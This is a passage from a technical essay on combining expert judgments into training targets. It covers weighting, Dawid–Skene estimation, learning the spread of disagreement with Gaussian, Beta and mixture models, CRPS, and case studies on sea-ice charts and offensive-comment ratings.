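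The theorem also doesn't show that more disagreement makes a group more accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in it. If every expert is accurate, the mean must be accurate too, because its squared error cannot exceed their average squared error. High variance doesn't guarantee an accurate mean, because changing an answer changes both the variance and the average individual squared error. Suppose the true value is again 0.3, and the expert who answered 1.0 had said 0.5 instead. The mean would have been exactly 0.3. Moving that answer up to 1.0 raises the variance from 0.044 to 0.124, but it raises the average individual squared error more, from 0.044 to 0.134.

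The theorem also depends on squaring the errors. Yudkowsky imagines a professor who tells students that their answers to a problem are all off in the same direction. The professor will deduct the square root of each student's error from their grade. Suppose two students are off by 1 and 9. If they keep their own answers, they lose 1 and 3 points, or 2 on average. If both switch to the average of their answers, each is off by 5 and loses 2.24 points. Yudkowsky thinks the students would still be wise to discuss the problem, and concludes that the value of sharing reasons does not come from the algebra of averaging.

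The economist Robin Hanson replied that a better rule is to average people's probability distributions and then choose the answer with the best expected score. Suppose one student is sure that the answer is 10 and another is sure that it is 20. The pooled distribution gives each answer a probability of one half. Under the square-root penalty, an answer of 15 has an expected penalty of 2.24, while 10 or 20 has an expected penalty of 1.58, so Hanson's rule does not recommend the midpoint. Under squared error it does, because the best answer is the mean of the pooled distribution, which equals the average of the individual means. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's reply as a defence of deferring to the group, but it makes the argument from the theorem work only if squared error is the loss that matters.

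*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the identity for weighted averages and likewise notes that it applies only to squared error. Similar identities exist for some other losses if the averaging method is changed to suit the loss. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) defines the matching average as the value with the lowest average loss relative to the individual predictions. For squared loss, this is the ordinary mean. For logarithmic loss on a yes-or-no question, it comes from taking the geometric mean of the odds, so forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 combine to 0.25 instead of 0.3.

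### Errors that experts share

The formula that Amin and colleagues applied to guesses about toxic comments also limits what a panel of experts can achieve. Write σ² for the variance of each expert's error and ρ for the correlation between any two experts' errors. Adding up K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by K², gives the variance of the average:

**σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)**

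For ten experts with ρ = 0.3, the variance of their average is 0.37σ². Three independent experts would have a slightly lower variance, 0.33σ². Adding more experts with the same correlation never brings the variance below 0.3σ². Page's version of the formula adds the square of any bias that the whole crowd shares, which averaging does not reduce.

Correlation also lowers the expected sample variance within the panel, to (1 − ρ)σ². For ten experts:

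| Correlation of errors | Disagreement within the panel | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ² | 0.10σ² |
| 0.3 | 0.70σ² | 0.37σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.10σ² | 0.91σ² |

The panel whose experts agree most here has the least accurate average. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless there is reason to think the experts' errors are independent.

Well-meant advice can cause shared errors. Mind Matters (2020) describes an experiment in which Jack Treynor, a finance scholar, asked students to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar. Their average was 871, close to the true number. Treynor then advised them to allow for the air space at the top and the thin plastic walls. The average rose to 979.2, an error of 15%.

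Passonneau and Carpenter make the same point about labels in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014). Two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. In a milder case, annotators of a corpus that one of the researchers helped build tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names.

### Giving better experts more weight

If some experts are more accurate than others, a weighted average can beat the plain one. Suppose three experts make independent errors that average to zero, with variances of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04. The weights that minimise the expected squared error are proportional to each expert's *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance. Here the weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the weighted average has an expected squared error of 0.0067. The plain average has an expected squared error of 0.01, the same as the best expert alone.

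The weights need not be exact. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) proves that a weighted average is still more accurate than an equally weighted one if each expert's weight lies anywhere between an equal share and the optimal weight. A bias that all the experts share does not affect this comparison, because any weights that add up to 1 leave it unchanged. But unequal weighting can be less accurate if the experts with the most weight are also the most biased.

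In the 1980s, Roger Cooke developed a method for measuring how accurate experts are in order to set the weights. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity of interest and for some calibration questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Experts get more weight if the true answers fall inside their ranges about as often as they should, and if the ranges are narrow.

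Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies that used the method, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They compared the plain average of the experts' medians with the median of a combined distribution, made by averaging the experts' whole distributions, as Hanson recommends. The plain average's error was typically 1.46 times the combined median's error when the distributions were weighted equally, and 1.65 times when they were weighted by performance. They reported these as improvements of 46% and 65%, which correspond to reductions in error of 32% and 39%.

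One question asked how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200. The 48 experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200.

A few very high answers can pull up the plain average, which may explain part of the gain. None of the six methods in the study's main comparison takes the plain median of the experts' medians, so the comparison doesn't show how much the full distributions add. The result also has little bearing on models that use squared loss, because if experts report their means, averaging those means gives the same prediction as averaging the distributions.

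The figure for performance weights has a further weakness, because Cooke and colleagues measured the errors on the same questions they had used to set the weights. In a separate test, they set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the combined distributions on the other 20%. The score rewarded accurate and narrow ranges. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The ranges from performance weights were narrower but statistically slightly less accurate.

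The researchers also checked whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which spreads any real skill evenly across the panel. If only luck were involved, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is good evidence that some experts are better at stating their uncertainty, although the researchers estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

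A clinic could apply the method by testing its specialists on past patients whose outcomes it knows. However, the evidence for performance weights comes from estimates of quantities, and the ophthalmologists in the running case gave probabilities of an event. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, note that probabilities need many more test questions because scores based on yes-or-no outcomes are unstable. To avoid using test questions, they weighted experts by signs of good judgment, such as the quality of their reasoning and their willingness to change their minds. On three datasets, most of the weighted methods beat the plain mean and median but performed much like one another. The choice among reasonable weights may therefore matter less than the effort spent designing them suggests.

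### Estimating reliability without known answers

The judgments themselves contain some information about who is reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to extract it and applies the method to errors in patients' records.

Suppose three graders, A, B and C, each say whether ten patients need treatment. They all agree about five patients. B is the odd one out on two patients, C on two others, and A on one. To keep the sums short, assume that both answers are equally common and that each grader has the same accuracy whichever answer is right. The procedure then works as follows:

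1. Take the majority answer as the truth for every patient.
2. Count how often each grader gives that answer. A does so for nine patients, and B and C for eight each, so their estimated accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8.
3. Use these accuracies and Bayes' rule to work out how likely each answer is. For the patient on whom A stands alone, the odds that A is right are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8)² = 0.56, or a probability of 36%.
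4. Re-estimate the accuracies, this time giving partial credit. A gets 0.36 of a correct answer for that patient, and B and C get 0.64 each. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

| Pass | A's accuracy | B's and C's accuracy | Probability that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Final | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

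The procedure overrules the majority here because B and C agree with each other on only six of the ten patients, while A agrees with each of them on seven. If B and C were both very accurate, they would agree more often. Ten patients are far too few to rely on, but the same reasoning works on thousands.

The full model estimates how common each class is and each annotator's error rate for each true class. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators choose category 1, but the model gives that category a probability of only 11%. Category 1 is rare, and both of those annotators often choose it by mistake.

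Much of the evidence that this procedure beats majority voting comes from simulations in which the errors follow the model's assumptions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With five labels per item, the procedure recovered 94.4% of the true labels and majority voting recovered 87.3%. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, the advantage shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

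Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, tested a version that trains a classifier at the same time, using cases with biopsy results. They scored the recovered labels by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With one simulated expert and seven simulated novices, the procedure scored 0.967 and majority voting scored 0.872. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the scores were much closer, at 0.944 and 0.937. The classifier still improved, scoring 0.879 compared with 0.828 under majority voting, though the sample was small.

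For numerical judgments, Raykar and colleagues alternate between averaging the experts' answers, with weights proportional to precision, and re-estimating each expert's error variance as the average squared distance from that weighted average. With only two experts, it is impossible to tell from the answers alone who is better, and the procedure can keep shifting weight to whichever expert starts with more. If one expert starts with 60% of the weight, that share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over the next three rounds, because each increase pulls the average closer to that expert's own answers. The version that also fits a model to the cases has an outside check, since it measures each expert's distance from the model's predictions.

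### When the case itself is ambiguous

The Dawid–Skene procedure assumes that every case has one true class, so, as Xu and Jurgens note, models of this kind attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than ambiguous cases. They can turn a close split into near-certainty. Suppose 100 annotators, each with an estimated accuracy of 80%, divide 60 to 40. Each vote multiplies the odds of the class it supports by 4, so the majority's 20 surplus votes give odds of 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. That confidence might be justified if the annotators are independently trying to identify a cat in a blurred photograph, but if they have different standards for what counts as sexist, the 40 dissenters may not have made a mistake.

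*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) shows this happening in DICES, a pair of datasets in which many people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. The procedure gave one label a probability above 99% for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It treated legitimate minority opinions as incompetence and put most of the probability on "unsafe". A model trained on these labels would learn to give one label a probability near 100% even for conversations on which the raters were split.

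Adding a difficulty score for each case helps only partly. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes one such model, GLAD, which gives each annotator an ability and each case a difficulty. GLAD can attribute disagreement to a hard case instead of a careless annotator, but it still assumes that the case has a right answer.

The procedure also assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true class. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which makes the same assumption to compare AI systems, warns that shared training or social influence can violate it. If B and C in the example above had trained together and made the same mistakes, they would often have agreed, and the procedure could have rated them above A. Asking the graders to judge the same patients again, or to explain their answers, might show whether A was mistaken or had a different view, but the procedure uses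 only the labels.

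## The case for predicting the full spread of numerical judgments

Dawid and Skene's procedure uses disagreement to work out which experts are reliable and then discards it. A clinic that seeks a second opinion whenever specialists would disagree still needs that information. On this view, the model should also learn the spread of the judgments, and a model that predicts only the mean is incomplete even when the mean is exactly right.

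Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) make the case in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* with ratings of how close two sentences are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5. Fifteen language researchers rated "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" against "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe", and their ratings ranged from 0 to 3.5.

A model trained on average ratings does not also learn the spread of the individual ratings. Learning the spread requires a loss that scores how well the model predicts it. Wang and colleagues tested a model trained on averages with about 15,000 pairs of Chinese sentences. Their best model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.85 with the average ratings. They estimated that model's uncertainty by repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched off. The raters' standard deviation averaged 0.26 on uncontroversial pairs and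 0.56 on contested ones, while the standard deviation of the model's repeated predictions averaged 0.19 and 0.20.

### A model with two outputs

The usual approach gives the model a second output, u(x), for the variance. Together, f and u define a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and training makes the observed judgments as probable as possible under that curve. Leaving out a constant, the loss for one judgment y is

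½ log u + (y − f)² / (2u)

The first term rises as the curve gets wider, and the second measures the error relative to the width. Averaging over the pool turns (y − f)² into the full loss, (f − m)² + v, so the average is

½ log u + ((f − m)² + v) / (2u)

Its slope with respect to f is (f − m)/u, which is zero when f equals the pool mean. Its slope with respect to u is zero at

**u = v + (f − m)²**

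For the five ophthalmologists, a model that predicts their mean of 0.4 learns a variance of 0.124, which reflects only the experts' disagreement. A model stuck at 0.2 learns a variance of 0.164, because it also includes the squared error of 0.04 between its prediction and the mean. This holds even if the judgments don't follow a bell curve, since the average loss depends on the judgments only through their mean and variance.

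No loss on single judgments can train a model to predict the variance alone, but this loss can train it to predict the mean and variance together. The obstacle to learning the variance alone doesn't arise here, because any mixture of two pools with the same mean and variance also has that mean and variance.

### Errors weighted by 1/u

The slope (f − m)/u is the slope of squared loss divided by the predicted variance. Training therefore adjusts the mean a tenth as strongly for a case with a predicted variance of 0.124 as for a case with the same error and a predicted variance of 0.0124.

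Like the lower weights for contested cases, these weights change the best prediction only if the model can't fit every pool mean. Suppose again that the model is a straight line and that three equal groups of patients have pool means of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Let v be 0.124 for the most damaged eyes and a tenth of that for the rest.

| Fitted line | Damage score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
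| Pool mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Squared loss | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Squared loss with weights 1/v | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian likelihood | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Maximizing the likelihood fits the most damaged eyes slightly worse than weighting by the true variances would. Because the fitted line misses that group, the group's learned variance rises from 0.124 to 0.170, which lowers its weight and makes the line miss it by more.

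*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this feedback on a sine wave with very little noise. A network trained with squared loss fitted the wave within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian likelihood, the network had still not fitted all of it after 10 million updates, even though it was flexible enough to do so, and it had learned a high variance in the regions it had not fitted. When u matches the squared error, the slope for one target becomes 1/(f − y), so larger errors get weaker corrections. An error of 0.5 gives a slope of 2, while an error of 0.05 gives a slope of 20.

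To fix this, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each case's loss by u raised to a power β and treat that factor as a fixed number when computing slopes. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary likelihood loss. With β = 1, the mean trains exactly as it would under squared loss, but the model still learns a variance. They found that β = 0.5 generally gave the best balance between accurate means and a good likelihood.

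Whether to use the 1/u weights depends on where the variance comes from. Targets are noisy and deserve less weight when the variance is real disagreement, but cases where it comes from the model's own error need more attention. In one of Seitzer and colleagues' datasets, which recorded sliding objects, the model trained with the likelihood treated a fraction of the data as highly uncertain and largely ignored it, and these turned out to be the most important points to predict correctly.

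Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, go further and reverse the weighting for tasks such as guessing ages from photographs, where rare cases are hard to learn. Their method trains the mean with a squared loss that gives *more* weight to cases with a high predicted variance, and trains the variance separately with the mean held fixed. Part of the weight depends on how rare the target value is. That part is risky for expert judgments because weights that depend on the outcome move the best prediction away from the ordinary mean, as they do in squared percentage error.

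### What panel averages teach the variance

Suppose the dataset contains only the average of K independent judgments per case. That average has mean m and variance v/K, so the same derivation now gives

**u = v/K + (f − m)²**

The variance the model learns is the variance of *averages* of K experts' judgments, plus the model's own squared error. The table shows this learned variance in the running case, where v is 0.124.

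| Experts in each average | Model predicts the pool mean | Model is off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.124 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.016 |

With twenty experts, most of the variance in the last column comes from the model's error and very little from disagreement. Adding experts improves the target for the mean but removes information about the spread.

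A model trained on five-expert averages could output a standard deviation of 0.16 and correctly describe how much such averages vary, but a single specialist's answer is typically 0.35 from the mean.

Multiplying the learned variance by K gives the variance among experts only if the predicted mean is exact, because the squared error is multiplied too. For a five-expert average and a prediction that is off by 0.1, the result is 0.174 instead of 0.124. The dataset builder can avoid this problem by keeping the separate judgments or by storing each panel's sample variance with its average. Even with separate judgments, u combines disagreement with the model's error, and separating them requires repeated judgments of the same case.

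### Variances that shrink to zero

Large neural networks can fit their training targets exactly, including the noise. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes how this makes a model far too confident about new cases. Once the error on a training case is zero, a smaller predicted variance always lowers the loss, so the predicted variance shrinks toward zero.

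Keeping the experts' judgments separate limits how far a model that memorises its training data underestimates v. One prediction cannot match two different answers, so the model can at best predict each panel's mean. The variance it learns is then the average squared distance of the judgments from that mean, which is (K − 1)/K times v in expectation. This is half of v with two experts per case and 80% with five. With only one judgment or one average per case, the model learns nothing about v.

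Jordahn and colleagues train the mean first, freeze it, and then fit the variance on cases the model has not seen. The model makes real errors on those cases, so the variance cannot collapse. They fit the variance with a simple layer that takes the network's intermediate features as input, since the final features may contain only what matters for the mean. In tests that included predicting the properties of molecules, this method did about as well as or better than training the mean and variance together. Several older methods also did well after the researchers recalibrated those methods' variances on unseen data.

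### Beta distributions for bounded scales

Many judgments have fixed limits, but a bell curve extends forever in both directions. An ophthalmologist's probability must lie between 0 and 1, yet a bell curve with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.124 gives a 17% chance to answers outside that range. A Beta distribution stays between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, which can have a single hump, lean to one side, or rise at both ends.

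To find the Beta distribution with a given mean and variance, a procedure called moment matching, compute

φ = m(1 − m)/v − 1, α = mφ, β = (1 − m)φ

In the running case, φ is 0.24/0.124 − 1 = 0.94, so α is 0.37 and β is 0.56. The formula requires m to lie strictly between 0 and 1, and v strictly between 0 and m(1 − m). Small panels often break the second condition. If all the experts agree, v is zero and φ is infinite. If a panel has two experts and they answer 0 and 1, v equals m(1 − m) and φ is zero.

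Matching the mean and variance does not guarantee a good fit. When α and β are both below 1, the curve rises toward both ends of the scale. Here it puts about 32% of the probability below 0.1, although none of the five experts gave an answer that low.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Pinitas and Maglogiannis (2026) applied this method to ratings of emotion in recorded conversations. Raters tracked arousal (how activated a speaker seemed) and valence (how positive the speaker seemed) over time. Small networks predicted the mean and standard deviation of the ratings for each three-second window, and moment matching turned these into a Beta distribution. The researchers scored the predictions by concordance correlation, which is 1 when predictions match the targets exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

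Models predicted the spread of ratings much better on SEWA than on RECOLA. On SEWA, which has three raters and 398 participants, models that used facial features, alone or with sound, scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the standard deviation. On RECOLA, which has six raters and 23 participants, no model scored above 0.07 for arousal or 0.28 for valence. The number of raters does not explain RECOLA's lower scores, since six raters give a better estimate of the spread than three. The means were also harder to predict on RECOLA, with a best score of 0.24 for arousal against 0.80 on SEWA, which suggests that the RECOLA inputs carried little information about how people would rate the clips.

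The SEWA result may partly reflect the fixed ends of the rating scale. When the average rating is near one end, raters have little room to disagree, so a model that predicts the mean well can predict some of the spread from that prediction.

Pinitas and Maglogiannis also compared the predicted curves with the ratings and found that, in most settings, the curves matched much more closely than a flat distribution did. But they represented the ratings by a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance, so the comparison can't detect panels that no Beta distribution fits, such as one with clusters at 0.2 and 0.7 and nobody in between.

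### Mixtures for split panels

A mixture handles such panels by adding several curves, each with its own weight. If part k has weight πₖ, mean μₖ and variance σₖ², and μ is the overall mean, the variance of the whole mixture is

Σ πₖσₖ² + Σ πₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The first sum is the spread within the parts, and the second is the spread between their centres. Suppose one part contains the ophthalmologists who answered 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the other contains those who answered 0.6 and 1.0. The spread within the parts is 0.017 and the spread between them is 0.107, giving a total variance of 0.124. Most of the disagreement is between a low camp and a high camp, which can't be seen from the total variance alone.

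Clearly split panels may be less common than high variances suggest. Wang and colleagues fitted mixtures of bell curves to the ratings of contested sentence pairs. The mixture fitted better than a single curve for 83% of 2,000 test pairs, but only 11% had a second curve with at least a fifth of the weight, and three pairs had a third such curve. In most cases, then, the ratings were spread around one centre. Wang and colleagues chose a single bell curve as the label for every pair.

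Estimating the shape of a distribution also takes many raters. If a pool's answers follow a bell curve, the sample variance of four answers typically misses v by about 80%, and that of fifteen still misses by almost 40%. Wang and colleagues found that four raters were enough for uncontroversial pairs, but on contested pairs the mean and standard deviation kept shifting until there were about fifteen raters.

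Wang and colleagues had four trained annotators rate all the pairs, then sent the 6,051 with a standard deviation above 0.5 to fifteen more people. On these pairs, the standard deviation averaged 0.76 among the first raters and 0.42 among the new ones. The researchers took the lower figure as a sign that the second round was more stable, but selection probably explains some of the drop. With only four raters, some pairs pass the cut-off because one person happened to give an unusual rating, and new raters are unlikely to repeat it. A dataset builder who collects extra judgments only for contested cases should therefore estimate the variance for those cases from the new judgments alone.

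### Scoring a whole distribution

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) grades a predicted distribution directly, whatever its shape. Let F(z) be the predicted probability that an answer is at most z. For a judgment y, the score is

∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the answer is at most z and 0 if it is higher. At each threshold z this is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question, and the integral adds up the thresholds. Lower is better. If the model puts all its probability on one number, the score is the absolute error.

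The split of the full loss applies at every threshold. Let G(z) be the share of the pool that would answer z or less. The yes-or-no answers at that threshold have mean G and variance G(1 − G), so the average score over the pool is

**∫ (F − G)² dz + ∫ G(1 − G) dz**

The first part is the *Cramér distance* between the predicted and actual distributions. The second depends only on the experts, so minimising the average score means minimising the Cramér distance, and the best prediction is the pool's own distribution.

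For the five ophthalmologists, the second part is 0.184, so no prediction can score lower. A model that puts all its probability on the mean, 0.4, scores 0.32, while one that spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 1 scores 0.217. Predicting 0.4 is ideal under squared loss, but it is a worse forecast of the next specialist's answer than the even spread.

Small panels do no harm here if the dataset keeps the separate judgments, because a random panel's share at each threshold equals G on average. If the dataset contains only panel averages, the model learns the distribution of those averages, which is too narrow. The score also does not divide by u, so the reward for shrinking the variance toward zero is limited.

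### Sea-ice charts from several services

Alkaee Taleghan, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Multi-Expert Interval Targets*, combined a mixture of Beta distributions with the Cramér distance to estimate sea-ice concentration, the fraction of the sea surface under ice, from satellite data. Analysts at national ice services chart this concentration for shipping and research. The dataset has 404 satellite scenes from 2025, 364 charted by two services and 40 by three. The researchers treated each service as one expert.

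The charts give ranges, such as 40–60%, so each label is uncertain even when the services agree. Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues treated every value within a range as equally likely, so the variance within a range is its width squared divided by 12. They then averaged the services' distributions with equal weight. If one service reports 40–60% and another reports 70–90%, the variance within the ranges is 0.0033 and the variance between their midpoints is 0.0225. Across the dataset, about 83% of the variance lay between services and 17% within the ranges.

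The model predicts a mixture of two Beta distributions for each point in the image. When there is a gap between two ranges, a single Beta has to cover it. In one example, the single Beta put 61% of its probability in the gap, compared with 20% for the mixture. But the Cramér distance constrains only the total distribution, so the two components need not correspond to the services' two opinions. *Decomposition matching* adds a penalty when the spread within the components differs from the spread implied by the ranges, or when the spread between the components differs from the spread between the services.

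The matching step also has a problem with small panels. It divides the squared differences between services by the number of services. With two services, the result is on average half the variance of a larger pool, so the penalty biases the predicted disagreement downward.

The researchers trained on 282 scenes, tested on 81, and scored each prediction by its absolute distance from the mean of the services' midpoints. Errors are in tenths, so an error of 1 is ten percentage points of ice cover.

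| Training method | Error with radar and microwave data | Error with radar only |
|---|---|---|
| One service's label | 0.809 | 2.221 |
| Soft labels | 0.769 | 1.879 |
| One Beta, trained on the range spanning all services | 0.641 | 1.820 |
| One Beta, Cramér distance | 0.709 | 1.484 |
| Two Betas, Cramér distance | 0.567 | 1.714 |
| Two Betas with matching | **0.559** | **1.230** |

The full method has 31% less error than the single-service baseline with both kinds of data. The comparison is not quite fair, because the baseline learned to copy one service but was scored against the mean of several. The Danish and US charts, the most common pairing, differ by 0.8 tenths on average, so a model that copied one of them perfectly would still miss their mean by up to about 0.4 tenths, half of the baseline's total error.

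A separate test in the same study mostly removes this mismatch by scoring the models against the individual charts. When two services give different values, every prediction from one value to the other has the same average absolute error, so copying one service carries no penalty. The full method's error on this test was 0.625, compared with 0.935 for the baseline, so the improvement is real, though keeping the disagreement may not be the main cause. Other models were trained only on US National Ice Center charts from 2018 to 2024, which contain no disagreement between services, and tested on the 2025 scenes. The two-part mixtures had errors of 0.626 and 0.562, while hard and soft labels gave 1.475 and 1.346. Much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from using ranges and a smooth distribution instead of eleven separate classes.

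The evidence on uncertainty is more directly relevant to the case for learning the spread. Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues measured each prediction's uncertainty by its entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many values. They then calculated the rank correlation of entropy with the services' disagreement and with the model's error.

| Training method | Correlation with disagreement | Correlation with model error |
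|---|---|---|
| One service's label | 0.015 | 0.747 |
| One Beta, likelihood averaged over services | 0.073 | **0.831** |
| Soft labels | 0.283 | 0.512 |
| Two Betas with matching | **0.397** | 0.177 |

Of these four methods, the full method is the best at predicting where analysts will disagree and the worst at showing where the model is wrong. The single-service model is almost the reverse. Its training data contain no disagreement, so its uncertainty reflects where the charts are hard for it to reproduce. An ice service could use the full method's uncertainty to choose scenes for another analyst, but it should not rely on that uncertainty to catch the model's mistakes.

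Matching causes part of this trade-off. After the researchers added it, the spread between the two Betas correlated more with the spread between services (0.500, up from 0.107) and less with the model's error (0.233, down from 0.635). The correlation between error and the disagreement among three separately trained models, a common measure of model uncertainty, also fell from 0.689 to 0.098.

The model also learned patterns of disagreement specific to the services it trained on. After training on Danish and US National Ice Center charts, it estimated ice cover reasonably well in scenes charted by two other services, with an error of 0.684, but its total uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.098 with their disagreement. Services have their own charting habits, so a model of disagreement among some of them may not apply to others.

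The study estimates the minimum error that disagreement among analysts causes when a model must match their individual charts with a single number. This minimum is highest at the ice edge, where the analysts differ most.

| Distance from the ice edge | Estimated floor | Full method's error | Error above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 km | 1.339 | 2.191 | 0.852 |
| 10–25 km | 1.041 | 1.791 | 0.750 |
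| 25–50 km | 0.546 | 1.195 | 0.649 |
| Over 50 km | 0.461 | 1.071 | 0.610 |
| No edge in the scene | 0.180 | 0.274 | 0.094 |

Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error near the edge comes from ambiguous labels, since the floor makes up 61% of it. But the model's avoidable error (last column) is also largest there, at almost a full tenth, so better modelling could still help where ships most need the charts.

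### Offensive comments on a graded scale

If a user needs only the variance, predicting it directly may be simpler than predicting the whole distribution. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) compared the two approaches on three collections of online comments. Raters had scored the comments for offensiveness or hate speech on three-point scales, or for toxicity on a five-point scale. One model learned each comment's sample variance directly, using squared loss. Others learned the share of raters at each point of the scale, and the researchers computed the variance from those shares.

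The direct model had the lowest squared error for offensiveness (0.195, against 0.206 for the best distribution model) and toxicity (1.005 against 1.056), and tied for hate speech at 0.197. This is partly because it trained on the same quantity that the test measured. The distribution models are also at a disadvantage when they cannot distinguish a comment that everyone finds harmless from one that everyone finds offensive. They must then predict a mixed distribution for both, which has high variance, while the direct model can correctly predict zero variance for both. In line with this, Zhang and Çöltekin found that the distribution models in particular rarely predicted a variance near zero for comments on which raters agreed.

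The distribution models did as well or better at ranking comments by how much people would disagree. The best rank correlations were 0.39 for offensiveness, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity. A model trained with the *earth mover's distance*, which measures how much probability has to move along the scale and how far, was best or nearly best on all three.

The plain earth mover's distance is the area between the two cumulative curves, ∫ |F − G| dz. The Cramér distance squares the gap before integrating, which matters with small panels because absolute error is minimised by the median. Suppose 10% of the pool would give a comment the top rating. About two-thirds of four-person panels would have no such rater, so the median share is zero. A model trained on these panels learns to predict zero with the plain distance, but the correct 10% with the squared gap.

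All the models underestimated sharp splits. Zhang and Çöltekin measured these with an *opposition index*, which is 1 when half the raters choose the low end of the scale and half the high end, and 0 when at least one end gets no ratings. For comments with an index near 1, the models predicted about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that such comments are rare in the training data and that a split may depend on the raters' backgrounds, which the text does not show.

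Chance also accounts for some of the shortfall. Suppose 70% of the pool would rate a comment harmless and 30% would rate it offensive, which gives an index of 0.6. Four random raters would split evenly 26% of the time, giving an index of 1. A model that estimated the pool's split perfectly would still predict 0.6, which would be scored as an underestimate in those cases.

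## The case for predicting shares of votes instead of a majority label

Averaging loses much less information when experts choose a class instead of giving a number. Five ophthalmologists who estimate a probability can reach a mean of 0.4 in many ways, so a model of their answers needs a second output for the spread. If three of them vote against treatment and two vote for it, the shares of 60% and 40% describe the whole distribution of individual votes. The majority label, "no", shows only which class got more votes, so it would be the same if all five had voted against treatment.

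### Squared loss on votes

We can average votes by writing each one as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class. A vote for "no" is (1, 0) and a vote for "yes" is (0, 1). Three "no" votes and two "yes" votes average to (0.6, 0.4), which is the soft label. Because a soft label is a mean, the algebra for means applies to it.

Write p for the pool's vote shares, q for the model's predicted probabilities and e for one expert's vote. The squared loss, ‖q − e‖², adds up the squared differences over all the classes. Adding and subtracting p inside the square gives a cross term that averages to zero, as it did for numerical judgments, so

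average of ‖q − e‖² = ‖q − p‖² + average of ‖p − e‖²

The last term simplifies because e contains a single 1. This makes ‖e‖² equal to 1 for every vote, and the average of p·e equal to ‖p‖². The term is then ‖p‖² − 2‖p‖² + 1, and

**expected loss = ‖q − p‖² + 1 − ‖p‖²**

This is the Brier score for any number of classes. The part that depends only on the experts, 1 − ‖p‖², replaces the pool variance. It is the probability that two experts drawn at random from a large pool vote differently. For a 60–40 split, it is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48, which is twice the 0.24 of the single-probability version because it counts the error on both classes.

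Sucar, del Burgo and Serrano-Pérez (2026), in *Deep learning from the crowd*, use ‖p‖², the sum of the squared vote shares, to measure how far volunteers agree about a galaxy's shape. They also give an exact formula for small panels, which counts only pairs of different voters. If five experts split three to two, 4 of the 10 pairs agree, so the exact formula gives 0.40, while ‖p‖² gives 0.52.

### Logarithmic loss on votes

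Logarithmic loss, also called cross-entropy, is −log of the probability that the model gave to the chosen class. If the model predicts (0.6, 0.4), each of the three "no" votes costs 0.511 and each of the two "yes" votes costs 0.916, for an average of 0.673. Everyone who chose class k incurs the same loss, and these voters make up a share pₖ of the pool, so the average over single votes is

−Σ pₖ log qₖ

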